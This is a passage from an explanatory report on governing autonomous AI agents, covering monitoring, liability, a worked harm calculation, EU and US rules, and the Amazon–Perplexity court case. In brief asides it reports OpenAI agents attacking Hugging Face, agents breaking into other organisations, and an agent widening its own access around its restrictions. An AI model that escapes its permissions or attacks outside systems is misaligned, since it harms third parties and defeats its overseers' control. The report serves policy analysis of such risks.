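Monitoring can catch some of these combinations because it follows the whole sequence. But it depends on people acting on alerts, and staff on duty at OpenAI let a test continue after an alert about the agents that later attacked Hugging Face.

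### Does competition wear limits away?

Chan and colleagues expect companies to deploy increasingly agentic systems even when they have known faults. Such systems need less human labour, so they are cheaper to run. They may also find better solutions, because they aren't limited to methods people have thought of. For example, the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that confused human experts. Armed forces and countries competing for prestige have similar incentives to deploy them.

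Narayanan and Kapoor reply that unsafe products often fail in the market. Among developers of self-driving cars, Waymo was cautious and became the leader. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind, and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. However, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies cut corners when the harm falls on other people, as it did in mining and meatpacking in the past. They propose regulating each industry so that companies pay for the harm they cause.

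Evidence from 2026 supports parts of both accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic paused work after their agents broke into other organisations, and OpenAI cancelled a release. But the software company that He and colleagues studied reviewed a smaller share of its code as its agents wrote more of it.

A company has a strong reason to restrict an agent that could delete the company's own database. It has less reason to prevent harm to strangers, particularly if they may never discover whose agent was responsible. Chan and colleagues note that any one company may also consider a danger to society as a whole too small to justify holding back.

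### Autonomy or permissions?

A rough formula separates the effect of supervision from the effect of access:

expected harm = actions × error rate × share of errors nobody catches in time × average harm per uncaught error.

Less supervision lets a larger share of an agent's errors go uncaught, and wider permissions increase the harm each error can do. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in 10,000 actions a month, and a reviewer would catch 80 of them. An uncaught error would cost $50 on average if the agent could only edit product descriptions, and $2,000 if it could also make payments.

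| Supervision | Narrow permissions | Wide permissions |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer catches 80% of errors | $1,000 | $40,000 |
| Nobody reviews the work | $5,000 | $200,000 |

In this invented case, permissions matter more than supervision, because an unsupervised agent with narrow permissions does far less damage than a supervised one with wide permissions. Removing the reviewer adds $160,000 to the expected harm when permissions are wide and $4,000 when they are narrow.

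The calculation assumes that permissions stay as the company set them. A capable agent that looks for ways around its restrictions can widen its own access, as OpenAI's did. A person or program has to watch such an agent for attempts to get out, however narrow its official permissions are. For most agents now in business use, restricting permissions is probably the better place to start, because it also limits the damage from prompt injection and mistakes that a reviewer misses.

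### Proposed controls

Researchers, companies and regulators have suggested several controls that stop short of banning autonomy. Some are already common, though few are universal.

| Measure | Problem it addresses | Use in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifiers | Websites cannot tell agents from people or find out who runs them | Some products have stable labels; signed requests are rare |
| Activity logs | Investigators cannot reconstruct what an agent did | Detailed logs documented for a minority of leading products |
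| Limited permissions | A mistake or attack can reach too much | Common in business, but often optional or badly configured |
| Confirmation before irreversible actions | Nobody can undo the mistake | Built into several coding and browser agents |
| Incident reporting | Other companies repeat the same failure | Mostly voluntary, with no common format for agents |
| Monitoring of public tools | Regulators learn of new risks too late | Tried with UK financial authorities |
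| Liability for deployers | A company profits from an agent while others bear the harm | Mostly left to general law |

Narayanan and Kapoor take several of their suggestions from older fields of engineering. One is the principle of least privilege, under which each user or program gets only the access it needs. The shop could let its agent read orders and propose changes but not delete anything. It could also keep old versions of every record so that an employee could reverse a bad edit.

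Circuit breakers stop a system automatically when it passes a safety limit. Stock exchanges tightened theirs after the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part. The shop could suspend its agent after 50 refunds in an hour, which would keep a fault from continuing all night without requiring anyone to approve the first 50.

Identifiers and logs work best together, because an identifier lets a website see whose agent is visiting and a log records what the agent did there. Each is missing from the public documentation of most products that Staufer and colleagues examined. Logs can also contain private messages and customer data, so a company that keeps more logs has more sensitive data to protect.

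Anthropic recommends training models to recognise when they are uncertain and ask for clarification. This could catch ambiguous requests that no fixed rule anticipates, but it would not help when an agent is confident but wrong.

Liability gives companies a reason to use the other controls. The business that deploys an agent usually chooses its permissions and decides who supervises it, so it can often prevent harm most cheaply. But it cannot fix faults in the model, and model developers would have less reason to fix them if only deployers had to pay for the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor assign the main responsibility for preventing accidents to both developers and deployers.

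### Binding rules in Europe and the United States

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act (2024) applies to agents, although it has no separate category for them. Since August 2025, it has required developers of general-purpose models to document their models and give information to the companies that build on them. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

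A second set of duties depends on what a product is for. Under the Act, an agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk because it affects people's employment. The seller has to build in logging and human oversight. The employer using the agent has to keep its logs for at least six months and assign competent people to oversee it. These duties do not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2027 and, for some products, August 2028.

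The Act requires that people be able to understand, override and stop a high-risk system, and it warns of their tendency to rely on the system too much. These rules are closer to the supervision Anthropic favours than to human approval of every action, which the Act does not generally require.

Chan and colleagues criticised an early draft of the EU AI Act because it classified systems by their data and setting, and so left highly agentic systems uncovered. The final version added rules for general-purpose models but still classifies most products by purpose. A coding agent with access to a live database would usually fall outside the high-risk category, even though it could delete the database.

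American states have also concentrated on model developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state. The framework must explain how the company uses outside assessors, but the law does not require an independent audit. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. Neither law imposes duties on businesses that only deploy agents.

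Privacy law can require businesses that deploy agents to undergo audits. California's privacy regulator has adopted rules that require cybersecurity audits of businesses whose use of personal data poses a significant risk, with the first reports due in 2028. Such an audit could examine which customer records an agent can open, but it would not test whether the agent makes good decisions.

### Voluntary standards and the White House accord

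US federal work on agents has so far produced voluntary guidance and standards projects. The US AI Safety Institute studied agent hijacking, a form of prompt injection, in work that Mitchell and colleagues cite. The institute's successor at the standards agency NIST began an initiative on agent standards in early 2026, covering security and ways for agents to identify themselves. Voluntary standards can still bind a company in practice, for example if a large customer requires them in a contract.

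On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord on advanced AI. According to the Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and sets no legal penalty for companies that ignore it.

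The accord concerns how the signatories run their own companies, so it places no duties on Perplexity, HubSpot or the many other businesses that build or deploy agents but have not signed. Its value for agents will depend on what the auditors examine, because an auditor who checked only for written procedures would not discover whether a company's agents stayed within their permissions.

### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

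Courts have begun to decide what agents may do on other companies' websites. In November 2025 Amazon demanded that Perplexity keep its Comet browser's shopping agent out of Amazon's store, then sued. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports Amazon's claim that Perplexity had earlier agreed to pause such shopping but resumed it with the agent disguised as an ordinary Chrome browser.

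Amazon argued that Perplexity's shopping agent secretly entered customers' private accounts and created security risks. Perplexity called Amazon's lawsuit an attempt to protect advertising, since agents "don't have eyeballs" to see it. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that in March 2026 a federal judge temporarily barred the agent from Amazon, finding strong evidence that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking.

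The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned the ban on 4 August. To succeed under the Act, Amazon would have to prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed its computers without authorisation, obtained information and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The judges concluded that Amazon would probably fail because Comet shops at its user's direction, so the user, rather than Perplexity, accesses Amazon. They added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). On 10 September the court left its decision in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

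This was the first ruling by a federal appeals court on whether agents acting for users can lawfully access online platforms. It concerned only a temporary ban, and Amazon can still argue its case in the lower court. The decision also does not settle who pays if Comet orders the wrong goods.

The court's reasoning fits an agent that a person has just told to buy something. If an agent starts by itself when a price falls, or chooses a shop its user has never heard of, it would be harder to claim that the user accessed the site. Greater autonomy could weaken the legal argument that protected Perplexity.

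The dispute also helps explain why not all agents carry identifiers. A clear label would help Amazon trace an agent that misused an account, but it would also make the agent easier to block. As long as websites are allowed to block agents that their customers have chosen to use, the developers of those agents have a commercial reason not to label them.
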